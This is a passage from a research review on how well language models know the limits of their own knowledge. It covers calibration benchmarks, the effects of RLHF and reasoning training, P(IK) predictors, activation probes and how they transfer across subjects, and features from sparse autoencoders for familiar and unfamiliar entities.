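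Very hard exam questions also test whether models notice their limits. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used questions from GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions. They asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and measured the calibration error. In a separate test, after the model had answered, they asked whether it thought it knew how to solve the problem, and counted how often its yes or no matched whether the answer was correct.

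Models can easily score well on both measures when the questions are this hard. A model that gets 10% right can score 90% on the yes-or-no test by always saying no, and reach a calibration error of zero by always reporting 10%. Li and colleagues found that the best of eighteen models, mostly from 2025, narrowly beat each human group's average on the whole benchmark. Most models still fell well short of people in the two areas that include these tests, but those areas also cover unrelated abilities, such as recognising one's own writing.

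### Confidence in several answers at once

One possible cause of overconfidence is the way researchers measure confidence. To measure P(True), they must show the model a particular answer, and the model may assign that answer a higher probability simply because it is in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) call this suggestibility in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

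The researchers tested whether this happens more when a model knows less. They had the open model Qwen3-8B generate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and measured the probability it gave to each answer being correct. They reduced the weight of answers that repeated or didn't contradict one another, then added up the probabilities. Only one of several incompatible answers can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1.

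On questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the total was sometimes close to 0, as it should be when a model identifies none of the candidates as right. But it was often very high, so its mean and median were both higher than on questions the model got right. Wang and Stengel-Eskin report the same trend on biographies and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

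This supports the idea that models accept claims more easily when they know little about the subject. However, the researchers treated wrong answers as a sign of missing knowledge, and a model can also answer wrongly because it has learned something false. The totals show that the probabilities are inconsistent but don't isolate the cause. Suggestibility would explain the inconsistency, but the experiment has no condition in which the model judges an answer without seeing it.

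The inconsistency is useful for correcting confidence. If a model gives 60% to each of five different birth years, the total is 300%, and scaling it to 100% reduces each to 20%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin average this corrected figure with the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer. On SimpleQA, the combination reduced calibration error by 0.092 on average compared with the best alternative. It also did better with ten calls to the model than repeated sampling alone did with a hundred.

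### What later training does to confidence

Most of these tests use finished models, so they can't show whether overconfidence comes from pretraining or from what developers do afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues compared the two stages in 2022. Their pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the answer options were labeled with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt.

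Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. Accuracy also fell, and even the largest model chose this option too rarely, including after twenty examples. With ordinary options, a model only has to decide which is most plausible. To choose "none of the above", it has to judge that every specific answer is wrong, which is closer to what an unfamiliar question requires. Good calibration on ordinary multiple choice is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar questions.

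Kadavath and colleagues then looked at models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's preferences. These models appeared very badly calibrated. Most of the problem went away when the researchers raised the temperature $T$, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 2.5$, a model that gives 95% to "true" and 5% to "false" gives them 76% and 24% instead. The same temperature largely repaired calibration on three tests. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option is most probable, so these models had apparently kept much of their information about which answers were right, and RLHF had mostly exaggerated the differences in probability between options.

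Kadavath and colleagues describe raising the temperature as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature can't fix. It also lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, so it can't help a model that is overconfident only on unfamiliar ones.

In a September 2026 review of later work, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that RLHF and instruction tuning still tend to harm calibration, even when accuracy improves. They attribute part of the harm to the chat format. Models trained this way are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the same answer comes from a user.

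Developers publish little that would show how far this holds for current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included some. Developers do publish other tests of honesty, such as those for invented facts and resistance to false premises in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure, according to the online summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, but this comparison doesn't include other developers' models.

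Comparisons between model generations suggest that stated confidence is improving. In the study by Şenol and colleagues, the newer model scored higher in all four of the old and new pairs they could test, though four pairs are too few to establish a trend. GPT-5.4-mini declined or hedged barely more often than GPT-4o mini, and nearly nine-tenths of its gain came from a drop in calibration error from 0.70 to 0.37. Claude 5 Sonnet declined or hedged less often than Claude 4 Sonnet (74% of the time against 82%), but its calibration error was also lower (0.14 against 0.40). Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so these comparisons don't show what training caused the improvement.

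### Reasoning models

Many recent models have been trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning could help a model detect its own uncertainty, or it could lead the model to justify a guess. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), a test of unanswerable questions, as evidence that training for reasoning can make models worse at declining to answer.

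Their own results are more favourable. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort, which was no better than standard. However, they averaged these scores over mathematics, spatial puzzles and recall, and reasoning might help more with mathematics and puzzles than with remembering a fact.

Ren and colleagues separated factual questions from mathematics. They conclude that reasoning often makes models worse at recognising their own failures, but for the Qwen3 models this is mainly true of mathematics:

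| Model | Factual questions: standard → reasoning | Mathematics: standard → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.7 → 19.3 | 36.6 → 12.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 → 19.0 | 23.3 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 → 35.6 | 24.5 → 18.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.2 → 65.0 | 52.2 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.2 → 40.5 | 84.8 → 0.0 |

All five got worse on mathematics, but three got better on factual questions. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems leads a model to assume that a solution exists. When it fails to find one, it attributes the failure to the question rather than to its own ability. This explanation fits mathematics better than factual recall. The comparison is also less clean because every model, including those in standard mode, was prompted to reason step by step.

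### What can distort these results

The wording of a prompt can produce some of the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In *ConfidenceBench*, for example, a model that reports 25% on an unknowable question may partly be following the instructions in the prompt. Ren and colleagues found that models were somewhat less accurate when the prompt allowed them to abstain than when it forced them to answer, although asking them to give a reason for abstaining did not reduce accuracy further.

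Models can also refuse for reasons unrelated to doubt. Most of the refusals in *ConfidenceBench* were on word-lookup questions, and most of those were about copyright. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions. *ConfidenceBench* scores these refusals as blind guesses, which it penalizes less than confident errors.

If test questions leak into training data, a model may learn the answers or learn which entities are invented. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private and compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so leaks don't seem to have affected its results so far. EHQ-3000 is entirely public, which makes it less reliable for models trained after its release. The *ConfidenceBench* questions are private, but this prevents other researchers from checking them.

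A model with web access could probably find the word from Harry Potter. It would instead need to detect when the pages it finds don't contain the answer. The blacked-out documents are the closest test of this, but they were short and synthetic.

Şenol and colleagues were also limited in which models they could test because they switched off reasoning. They left out newer Gemini models, whose reasoning they couldn't disable, and GPT-5.5, which didn't respond reliably enough. Their results therefore mostly cover smaller or older models and may not hold for the strongest ones in normal use.

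These tests also need a way to mark the answers. Ren and colleagues used another language model, as did Wang and Stengel-Eskin, who confirmed that its marks agreed well with human ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a miscalibrated judge can bias a whole ranking. Marking by simple rules can also go wrong. When Şenol and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the provider cut off about a third of the model's answers in mid-sentence, and the rules counted the fragments as real answers. The model ranked last of fifteen on the original labels but would have ranked sixth if the fragments had counted as hedged, so the researchers left it out of the ranking.

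## Predictors of what a model knows, trained on one subject and tested on others

The stated confidence of released models is often a poor guide to their accuracy. Researchers can get better estimates by having a model answer many questions, grading the answers, and training a predictor on the grades. These predictors work well on new questions of the same kind. But people ask models about many subjects, so a predictor also has to work on questions unlike those it was trained on.

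### Training a model to predict its own success

P(IK), the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, is the best-known predictor of this sort. Kadavath and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions. They had the model answer each question 30 times, with ten solved examples in the prompt to keep the answers in the right format. Each answer became a training example that paired the question with the label "I know" if the answer matched the reference answer, or "I don't know" if it didn't. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones therefore appeared 20 times with the first label and 10 times with the second.

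Next they gave the model an extra output, which converts its internal state at the last token of the question into a probability $p$. If $k$ of the 30 answers were right, the average loss for that question is

$$-\frac{k}{30}\ln p-\left(1-\frac{k}{30}\right)\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = k/30$, so the best prediction for the question with 20 right answers is 67%. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model together with the new output, so training could change the model's internal states to make the prediction easier. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage. They hoped that examples in the prompt would help this version on new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gain.

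P(IK) measures how often the model is right, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, which could be right about 75% of the time by picking at random.

### How P(IK) did on other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of the predictor on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, writing short Python functions, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a story passage. They tested both versions on all four tasks and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems that neither had trained on. The results below are for the model with 52 billion parameters. Higher AUROC and lower Brier scores are better.

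| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

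The predictor trained only on trivia was better at separating questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong in arithmetic than in trivia. Its Brier score was still worse on arithmetic because its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. Adding arithmetic to the training data improved the separation on arithmetic a little and cut the Brier score by more than three quarters.

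The trivia-only predictor did much worse on LAMBADA. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always saying 50%. It gave low probabilities to nearly all the passages, including the many that the model could complete.

On the new tasks, the trivia-only predictor's errors were mostly underconfidence. A product that declined to answer whenever P(IK) fell below 50% would therefore refuse many questions it could have answered. Readers told only that a predictor "transfers poorly" can't tell whether to expect this failure or the confident guessing of released models.

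After training on more tasks, but still not on GSM8K, the predictor ranked GSM8K problems better but went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on them. Its Brier score still improved. Kadavath and colleagues warn that this score is somewhat misleading, because the model failed most GSM8K problems and a predictor can score well just by giving low probabilities.

Larger models also produced predictors that ranked new tasks better, at least in the three tasks on which Kadavath and colleagues compared sizes.

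### What happens when the prompt contains the answer

P(IK) also changed when Kadavath and colleagues put relevant information before the question. The predictor gave 18% for "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" alone and 78% when the question followed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, even though it had been trained only on questions without articles. Adding articles raised the average P(IK) across trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text.

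The question is the same in both cases, so the predictor can't be relying only on how hard the question sounds. It might still be responding to any text on the right topic, whether or not the text contains the answer. The trivia comparison doesn't test this, but Kadavath and colleagues ran a relevant check by adding part of a worked solution to each GSM8K maths problem. P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of the solution. Solutions leading to a wrong answer raised it less than good ones did, and solutions to a different problem lowered it. So the predictor could distinguish helpful from unhelpful text to some extent, although wrong solutions still raised P(IK).

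### New subjects

LAMBADA and GSM8K differ from trivia in subject, format and difficulty, so the P(IK) table can't show which difference makes the predictor perform worse. Later experiments separate these differences better, though rarely cleanly. They suggest that a new subject harms performance least, a new format or skill harms ranking most, and a change in difficulty mostly harms calibration.

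The best evidence on transfer between subjects comes from *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), which used probes. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Training a probe doesn't change the model.

The researchers recorded the activations $h$ at the end of each TriviaQA question, before the model had produced any of its answer. They averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction $w$. The probe scores a new question by how far its activations lie along that direction from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

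$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A high score means that the activations resemble those the model had before right answers. For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a second predictor that sees only the text of the question, and they also asked each model to state its confidence. Averaging their results over the six open models they tested, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, gives these AUROC values:

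| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Text-only predictor trained on trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The probe did about as well on birth years as on trivia, and better on cities. The text-only predictor was slightly ahead on trivia but fell well behind on both of these. It had probably learned which trivia topics each model was weak on, and that is little help with a list of cities. (Whether the probe's advantage means that it reads the model's own knowledge is a harder question, which takes other experiments to answer.)

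The probe ranked sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" well but failed on word problems, so mathematics as a subject doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. A word problem takes several steps to solve, and the probe reads the activations before the model takes the first.

In one exception to the averages, the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, ranked simple sums better than the probe did (0.91 against 0.84). It also did better on GSM8K, where the probe was at chance.

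Varied training data helps probes transfer. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on the narrower sets instead, some transferred well and others didn't, and most of the resulting directions had little in common. TriviaQA gave the best transfer overall. The number of questions mattered much less, since 2,560 worked as well as 48,540.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for probes that judge whether a statement is true, rather than whether the model will answer correctly. Probes trained on statements about what medicines treat scored an average of 0.818 on statements about where cities are, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Statements defining words, which cover many topics, made better training data than statements about cities.

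### New formats and skills

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared how well probes work on a new dataset in a familiar format and on one in a new format. They used seven datasets in three formats: short factual answers, yes-or-no questions, and multiple choice. They trained probes on one dataset at a time, using 19 summaries of what happens inside the model as it answers. The table includes four of these summaries, which are enough to show the pattern. The first column of AUROC values is an average over five models, and the other two are for Qwen3-8B.

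| What the probe reads | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Activations averaged over all tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

For the first three, a new dataset in the same format reduced performance little or not at all, while a new format removed most of the advantage over chance. Moving from general trivia to science questions is a change of subject, so this result agrees with those on cities and birth years.

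Internal Variance is the exception. It consists of just three numbers. One is the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The other two measure how much the activations vary between layers, the successive stages of the model's computation. If $\bar h_l$ is the average activation at layer $l$ and the last layer is $L$, one of them is

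$$1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\frac{\bar h_l}{\lVert\bar h_l\rVert}\right\rVert$$

This is 0 when the activations point the same way at every layer and approaches 1 when their directions cancel out.

A probe that reads thousands of activations can pick up features of multiple choice unrelated to knowing the answer, which is much harder for a probe that reads only three numbers. In the same study, more complex probes generally transferred worse, which fits this explanation. But each of the three numbers is unreliable when used alone. Entropy scored 0.39 on new datasets and 0.42 on new formats, both worse than chance. For each of the other two, probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders.

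It is too early to treat Internal Variance as the solution. It builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers, and the ranking of the methods changed a great deal when they repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 12B. Compact summaries still tended to hold up better on Gemma, but no single summary was best on both models.

The datasets in these three groups differ in the skills they require as well as in format. For example, one of the yes-or-no sets supplies a passage to read, and one of the multiple-choice sets tests common sense. Part of the loss may therefore come from differences in skill. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes on ten datasets, including trivia, maths, sentiment analysis and pronoun puzzles, and let the models answer freely. The probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, such as two tests of factual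 recall. Between other tasks, they did no better than simple measures based on token probabilities, which need no training.

Weak probes don't explain the poor transfer, because Orgad and colleagues had improved theirs by reading the activations at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one Mistral model on TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response. They conclude that models have several separate representations of truthfulness, one for each kind of skill, rather than a universal one. The results on medicines and cities don't contradict this, since both subjects call for factual recall.

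Two other studies suggest that a predictor can still work on quite different questions when the skill stays the same. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from premises. Their 600 proofs combined 30 logical structures with 20 topics. They trained a probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the probe's AUROC was 0.964, even though the model answered yes every time.

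*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a predictor that worked across question formats. The predictor is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the past successes and failures of several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It also predicted success on TriviaQA, which has no answer options, and it worked for two models whose answers it had never trained on. Both tests mostly measure factual recall, so the result suggests that a change of format alone needn't ruin a predictor, at least when the training data cover many subjects. But a fine-tuned language model is a much more powerful predictor than a simple probe, so this result isn't directly comparable with results from probes. A cleaner experiment would put the same questions to the same model with and without answer options.

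### From short answers to long texts

People often ask for longer texts, such as biographies or summaries, which can mix true and false claims. Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets, then tested the probes on individual claims in texts that three models had written about 500 people, books, cities and other entities.

Probes trained on one subject were still somewhat useful on others. For Qwen3-8B, the probes based on compact summaries were among the best methods on average. For the Gemma and Llama models, methods that need no training, such as token probabilities or agreement between samples, were often as good or better. Several probes were close to chance on some subjects. The probes have the practical advantage of needing no marked claims from the new subject and only one response from the model, whereas the sampling methods used five.

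Probes trained on labeled claims from long texts still do worse on other subjects. Srey and colleagues also trained a probe on 256 claims from biographies written by Qwen3-8B. Its AUROC was 0.78 on other claims from the same set, 0.65 on a second set of biographies, and 0.62 on average across seven other subjects, from artworks to films.

So most of the drop happened before the subject changed. The two sets of biographies came from slightly different prompts about different people. In the first set, 33% of the claims were true, compared with 67% in the second. The language model that marked the claims had reference texts to check them against for the first set but not for the second. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and inconsistent marking might explain part of the drop.

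### Easier and harder questions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, directly studied a change in difficulty. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction problems. The target confidence for each problem was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, so an easy sum of a generally hard type would get a low target. They then tested the model on two other sets of questions. One set had questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and was much easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% on the training problems. The other had multiplication and division problems, which were somewhat harder than the training problems.

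| Source of confidence | Brier score, easier set | Brier score, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Token probability of the answer, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| One constant figure, chosen on the training set | 0.341 | 0.153 |

On the easier set, stated confidence did far better than the alternatives, though it was still too low. On the harder set, it did no better than giving the same confidence for every question, and worse than the original model's token probabilities. Lin and colleagues say that stated confidence generalised reasonably well to both sets, which seems to overstate the result on the harder one.

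A short calculation shows why an easier test makes a predictor underconfident. Suppose a predictor has learned from questions of which the model gets a share $\pi$ right, and the share on the new questions is $\pi'$. Suppose also that right answers give the predictor the same kind of evidence in both sets, and so do wrong answers. The correct new confidence $p'$ is then related to the old confidence $p$ by

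$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

With the experiment's accuracies of 21% and 65%, the last factor is about 7. An answer the predictor rates at 50% should get 87%, and one it rates at 20% should get 64%. Every answer's odds change by the same factor, so the answers stay in the same order. A change in difficulty can therefore ruin calibration without affecting AUROC, much as happened when P(IK) was trained on trivia and tested on arithmetic.

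Someone could use this formula to correct every confidence if they knew the model's accuracy on the new questions, but they would have to mark some of the answers first to find it out.

In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe's ranking held up when the problems changed in difficulty. The probe predicts whether a model's reasoning on a maths problem will end in a right answer. A probe trained on GSM8K worked nearly as well on the competition problems in OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. The gap was slightly larger when the probe was trained on hard problems and tested on easy ones, but the transferred probe still beat every baseline. The test measured accuracy on the problems the model still answered after abstaining on a given share. That accuracy depends mainly on ranking, so the test doesn't show that the probe's probabilities were still right.

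Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a probe can rank questions well on a new subject but be poorly calibrated for it. For Ministral 8B, the trivia-trained probe ranked city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.84. But with a cutoff chosen on trivia, its predictions of whether each answer would be right were no better than a coin toss. A probe and cutoff fitted to city questions were right 77% of the time. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was 62% with the trivia-trained probe and 78% with the city-trained one. A good AUROC on a new subject therefore isn't enough for a developer who wants a model to say "I don't know", because that requires choosing a cutoff.

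There is less evidence on whether newer methods of training models to state their confidence avoid this. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) also fine-tuned models to report their confidence as a number, in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues cite that paper to support the claim that researchers disagree about how well methods of estimating confidence perform.

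### Clues in the answers and mistakes in the marking

A predictor can also appear to transfer for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. When models wrote free-form answers, Villuri and colleagues found that ten simple features of the answer text predicted correctness on new datasets at least as well as probes did. A probe that uses activations from during or after the answer may be relying on the same features. P(IK) and the probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues are less open to this problem because they make their predictions before the model answers.

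Marking errors can distort the results for any of these predictors. For example, if a rule wrongly marks long answers as incorrect, a probe trained on those marks can learn to detect long answers. If the same rule marks the new dataset, the probe will seem to have transferred. Villuri and colleagues found that rule-based marks can create a similar false signal, and that testing on new data doesn't expose it.

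Srey and colleagues compared several automatic markers with a person's marking on 100 answers from each of three datasets. On science questions, a common measure of word overlap agreed with the person only 55% of the time, while a language model acting as judge agreed 94% of the time. On TriviaQA the figures were 85% and 98%. Probes also ranked answers best when trained on the judge's marks. Kadavath and colleagues also marked TriviaQA by matching text, though not with the word-overlap measure, so some of the "I don't know" labels used to train P(IK) may have been given to correct answers.

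## Whether internal signals reflect the model's own knowledge

A predictor can correctly predict whether a model can answer a question without detecting anything about what that model knows. For example, a predictor that had only learned which questions sound hard would usually be right that a model can name the capital of France but not the deputy mayor of a small French town in 1950. P(IK) and the trivia-trained probes could in principle work this way. That would be a problem for unfamiliar questions, because which questions are unfamiliar varies from model to model.

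### Predicting one model's answers from another model

To test whether a predictor uses a model's own knowledge or only properties of the question, researchers record which questions model A answers correctly and train three predictors of those results. One uses A's activations, another uses model B's activations on the same questions, and the third uses a text embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the question's content. Neither B's activations nor the embedding draws on A's memory. If A's activations don't predict A's success any better than these do, the comparison gives no evidence that the first predictor uses A's own knowledge.

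Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022. They took two models with 12 billion parameters and the same design but different pretraining text. One saw a high-quality dataset four times, while the other saw it once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained a P(IK) predictor for each model on trivia and compared the predictions on test questions that only one of the models answered correctly:

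| | 650 questions only A answered correctly | 826 questions only B answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) for A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) for B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

A shared measure of difficulty can't produce this pattern, because it would put the two groups of questions in the same order for both models. But the differences are only about six percentage points, and each model's average is below 50% even on the questions it got right.

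There is also a way to get this result without reading a model's memory. Each predictor had trained on its own model's successes and failures, so it could have learned from the wording of the questions that, say, B is good at pop music. Kadavath and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem. They trained predictors of A's results starting from A and from B, then did the same for B's results:

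| Model the predictor started from | AUROC for predicting A | AUROC for predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Starting from B helped a little in predicting B, but starting from A gave no advantage in predicting A. Kadavath and colleagues call these results mixed but encouraging, though only the result for B seems encouraging.

### How agreement between models hides private knowledge

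Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that a model may have private information about what it knows even if its own activations predict its success no better than another model's do. In their experiments, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If one model's activations indicate that it will succeed, they therefore usually indicate that the other will too, which could hide any advantage from private information.

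The researchers trained probes on activations at the end of each question, before the model answered. They first tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math questions. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no clear advantage. Gemma 2 9B was a partial exception on factual questions, but its activations were also usually the best of the alternatives for predicting the other models, so it probably represents questions better in general.

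Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could have learned to predict A's successes by detecting B's failures. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with a model's own activations than with those of the best other model, in a version of the experiment that added the larger Qwen3-32B. HotpotQA is another set of factual questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

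| Model whose success the probe predicts | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

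All eight advantages on factual disagreements were statistically significant. The advantage was weaker and less consistent on Mintaka, the third factual set. There was no advantage on mathematics, and for the three smaller models, another model's activations often did better on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems. That comparison is less certain because each pair of the original models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

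The depth at which the signal appears also fits the idea that the probes detect recall. On factual questions, a model's own activations had no advantage in the early layers, but one emerged around the tenth to fifteenth layer and grew from there. On maths questions, they had no consistent advantage at any layer. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure, which any model can read from the text.

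The advantage is real but very small. The researchers also report each difference as a share of the distance to a perfect score, so the AUROCs can be calculated. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the AUROC was about 0.75 with Gemma's own activations and 0.73 with the best alternative. On the disagreements, where private knowledge would matter most, these fell to about 0.53 and 0.50, so even the better probe was barely better than chance.

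Testing only on questions where the models disagree may also exaggerate the advantage of using a model's own activations. If a probe has learned to treat signs of B's success as signs of A's success, those signs lead to wrong predictions whenever the models disagree. The probe on B's activations can then do worse than chance. This happened for Gemma on TriviaQA, where the probe on the other model's activations scored about 0.48 at the best layer, compared with 0.56 for Gemma's own. The gap would still be evidence that activations contain information specific to one model, but it overstates how much that information would add in ordinary use.

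### How much the text explains

Much of what these probes detect comes from the names and topics in a question. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, placed in a sentence of the form "This text discusses …". On TriviaQA, the probes kept 75% of their advantage over chance; for example, an AUROC of 0.70 would fall to 0.65. On GSM1K, they did no better than chance. The probes still read the activations of the model whose success they were predicting, so this was not a text-only control. They may have detected that a singer's name is obscure in general, or that it is unfamiliar to this model in particular.

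Xiao, Patil and colleagues argue against private knowledge in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025). Their single predictor, trained on the past results of several models, did about as well as predictors built for one model. It is useful for deciding which answers to trust, but its success could come from the large overlap in what models know, so the result doesn't rule out a small private signal on questions where their knowledge differs.

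The text of an answer can also help predict whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues compared probes with ten features of the answer, such as length and completeness. For a 4-billion-parameter model, these features reached an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.818 for a probe, and adding the probe's information to them didn't help. This was because the small models were writing the conclusions of logical arguments, and they often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion.

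These features should help much less with factual recall, because a wrong birthday looks just like a right one. But the study also raises a doubt about predictions made before the answer, because four simple measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, transferred better than any probe.

Villuri and colleagues also found that a model's output probabilities can contain most of what a probe detects. Although Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to every logic question, the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. Raising the score required for a "yes" increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage was only 0.008.

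The gap may be larger for facts. Villuri and colleagues cite *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025), which reports a 40% relative gap between what internal states reveal about factual answers and what token probabilities reveal.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers have to change a signal to find out whether it affects the answer.

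Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a few directions from a large set. Each direction, called a feature, tends to be active for one recognisable kind of content.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. For each feature $j$ and type of entity $t$, they then calculated

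$$s_{j,t} = f^{\,\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\,\text{known}}_{j,t}$$

where $f$ is the share of entities for which the feature is active. To find a general sign of unfamiliarity, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. A feature that only recognised obscure films would therefore lose. They found a general sign of familiarity in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

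In Gemma 2 2B, the familiarity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the unfamiliarity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best distinguished familiar from unfamiliar entities were in the middle layers. The unfamiliarity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

To strengthen a feature, the researchers added its direction $d$ to the activations $x$ at the end of the name and at the end of the prompt:

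$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

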